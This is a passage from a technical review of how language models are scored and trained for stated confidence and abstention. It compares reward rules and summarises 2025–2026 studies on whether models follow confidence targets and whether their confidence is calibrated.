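The two approaches are related in the same way as the Brier score and the elementary scores. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rescale the confidence-target score so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer $-1$ and abstaining $2t-1$. Answering still has the higher expected score only when $p>t$. If the model states $q$ and answers only at targets below $q$, its score at target $t$ is 1 for a right answer or $2t-1$ for a wrong one, minus the elementary score at threshold $t$. Averaged evenly over all targets, the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the elementary scores give the Brier score, so the average is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

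The average also explains why this reward favours better answers. At each target, the model can choose the better of answering and abstaining, and a higher $p$ never lowers the value of the better option. A higher $p$ therefore never lowers the average over targets.

The scale matters here too. A uniform average of the original scores, like an average of net benefit, corresponds to the repaired version of absolute error. That rule is unbounded, but the reward still favours better answers because the slope of $L$ never exceeds 1. Damani and colleagues require the rule to be bounded, which is sufficient but not necessary.

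Wu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a random target in each prompt, but its refusals hardly depended on the target, and it refused too often even when the target was 0. They then trained it to state a confidence and applied the target afterwards. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, this raised the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Each gain is relative to the model's own results without abstention, so the comparison doesn't show which model solved more problems.

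### Do models follow a stated target?

A confidence target works as intended only if the model applies it, and tests from 2026 show that many models apply it poorly. In the journal version's experiment, the four frontier models of early 2026 abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, even on hard questions where their confidence was low. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain didn't fix this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models responded partially to stated thresholds. In its fitted model of the decisions, a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point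 rise in the threshold.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separates the effect of the target from that of the prompt's wording, using trivia questions and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

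Some decisions also contradicted each other. One model abstained at one target but answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions. This can be justified only if the stated target changed the model's belief about the answer.

Models may also fail to compare a probability with a threshold even when they have both. Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give that answer. Their decisions barely changed with the threshold.

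Training can help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to follow whatever target the prompt states, while largely preserving its other abilities. Moon's attempts were less successful. A model he trained on targets of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four targets made the answer rate fall as the target rose, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer 93% of questions at a target of 0.75. Moon tested short factual questions on models far smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so his results are weak evidence of how well the best models follow a target.

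### What the confidence covers

A strict rule for scoring stated confidence gives the best expected score only when a model states the probability that its chosen answer is right. The rule doesn't score the probabilities of the other answers. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 50% chance of being right. It might give "Lyon" the other 50%, or spread it over twenty cities. In both cases the best response is "Paris" with a confidence of 0.5, although a user could check the alternatives much more easily in the first case.

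Damani and colleagues consider only one answer because listing and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical. When they sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. On datasets outside its training, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach towards distributions over several answers.

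The confidence a model should report also depends on how the evaluator marks answers. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the reference text exactly. A model trained on this reward should report the probability of an exact match, which is lower than the probability of being right if the model might word a correct answer differently from the reference.

### Users with an unknown tolerance for error

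A single confidence target suits users whose penalty for a wrong answer matches it. Suppose a model faces four equally common types of question, and its answers to them have a 95%, 80%, 60% and 20% chance of being right, respectively. With a fixed target of 0.75, it answers only the first two types. If it instead states these probabilities, each user can apply their own threshold. The table gives the average score per question, using each user's own penalty for a wrong answer.

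| User's threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model with a fixed target of 0.75 | User applies own threshold to stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

The lenient user misses answers worth having, while the cautious user gets answers that are too risky and, by relying on them, does worse than with no model at all. Neither user can correct this, because they see only the answer, not whether the model's confidence was 0.76 or 0.99.

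Putting each user's confidence target in the prompt would solve the problem if the model followed it. An evaluator could also ask the same question with several targets. If a compliant model answers at 0.75 and abstains at 0.9, its confidence lies between those values. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that users rarely state a target in real prompts. Stated confidence is more convenient for users because they can decide how much risk to accept after seeing the answer.

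This works only if the confidence is calibrated for the user's questions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) explains that calibration lets users set a confidence cutoff directly from the accuracy they need, but only for the task used for calibration. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other datasets, so a user with a different kind of question can't assume that answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time.

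Moon found a similar limit when he applied the threshold outside the model. He asked each model whether its answer was correct, recalibrated the probability it gave to "yes", and kept the answer only if the result exceeded the target. When he recalibrated on questions from the same datasets as the test questions, the models answered 46% of questions at a target of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly outscored the prompt that offered "I abstain" at 0.5, but the differences at the higher targets were small or uncertain. When he recalibrated on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and tested on another, PopQA, the models answered too many questions at 0.75 and scored worse than if they had always abstained.
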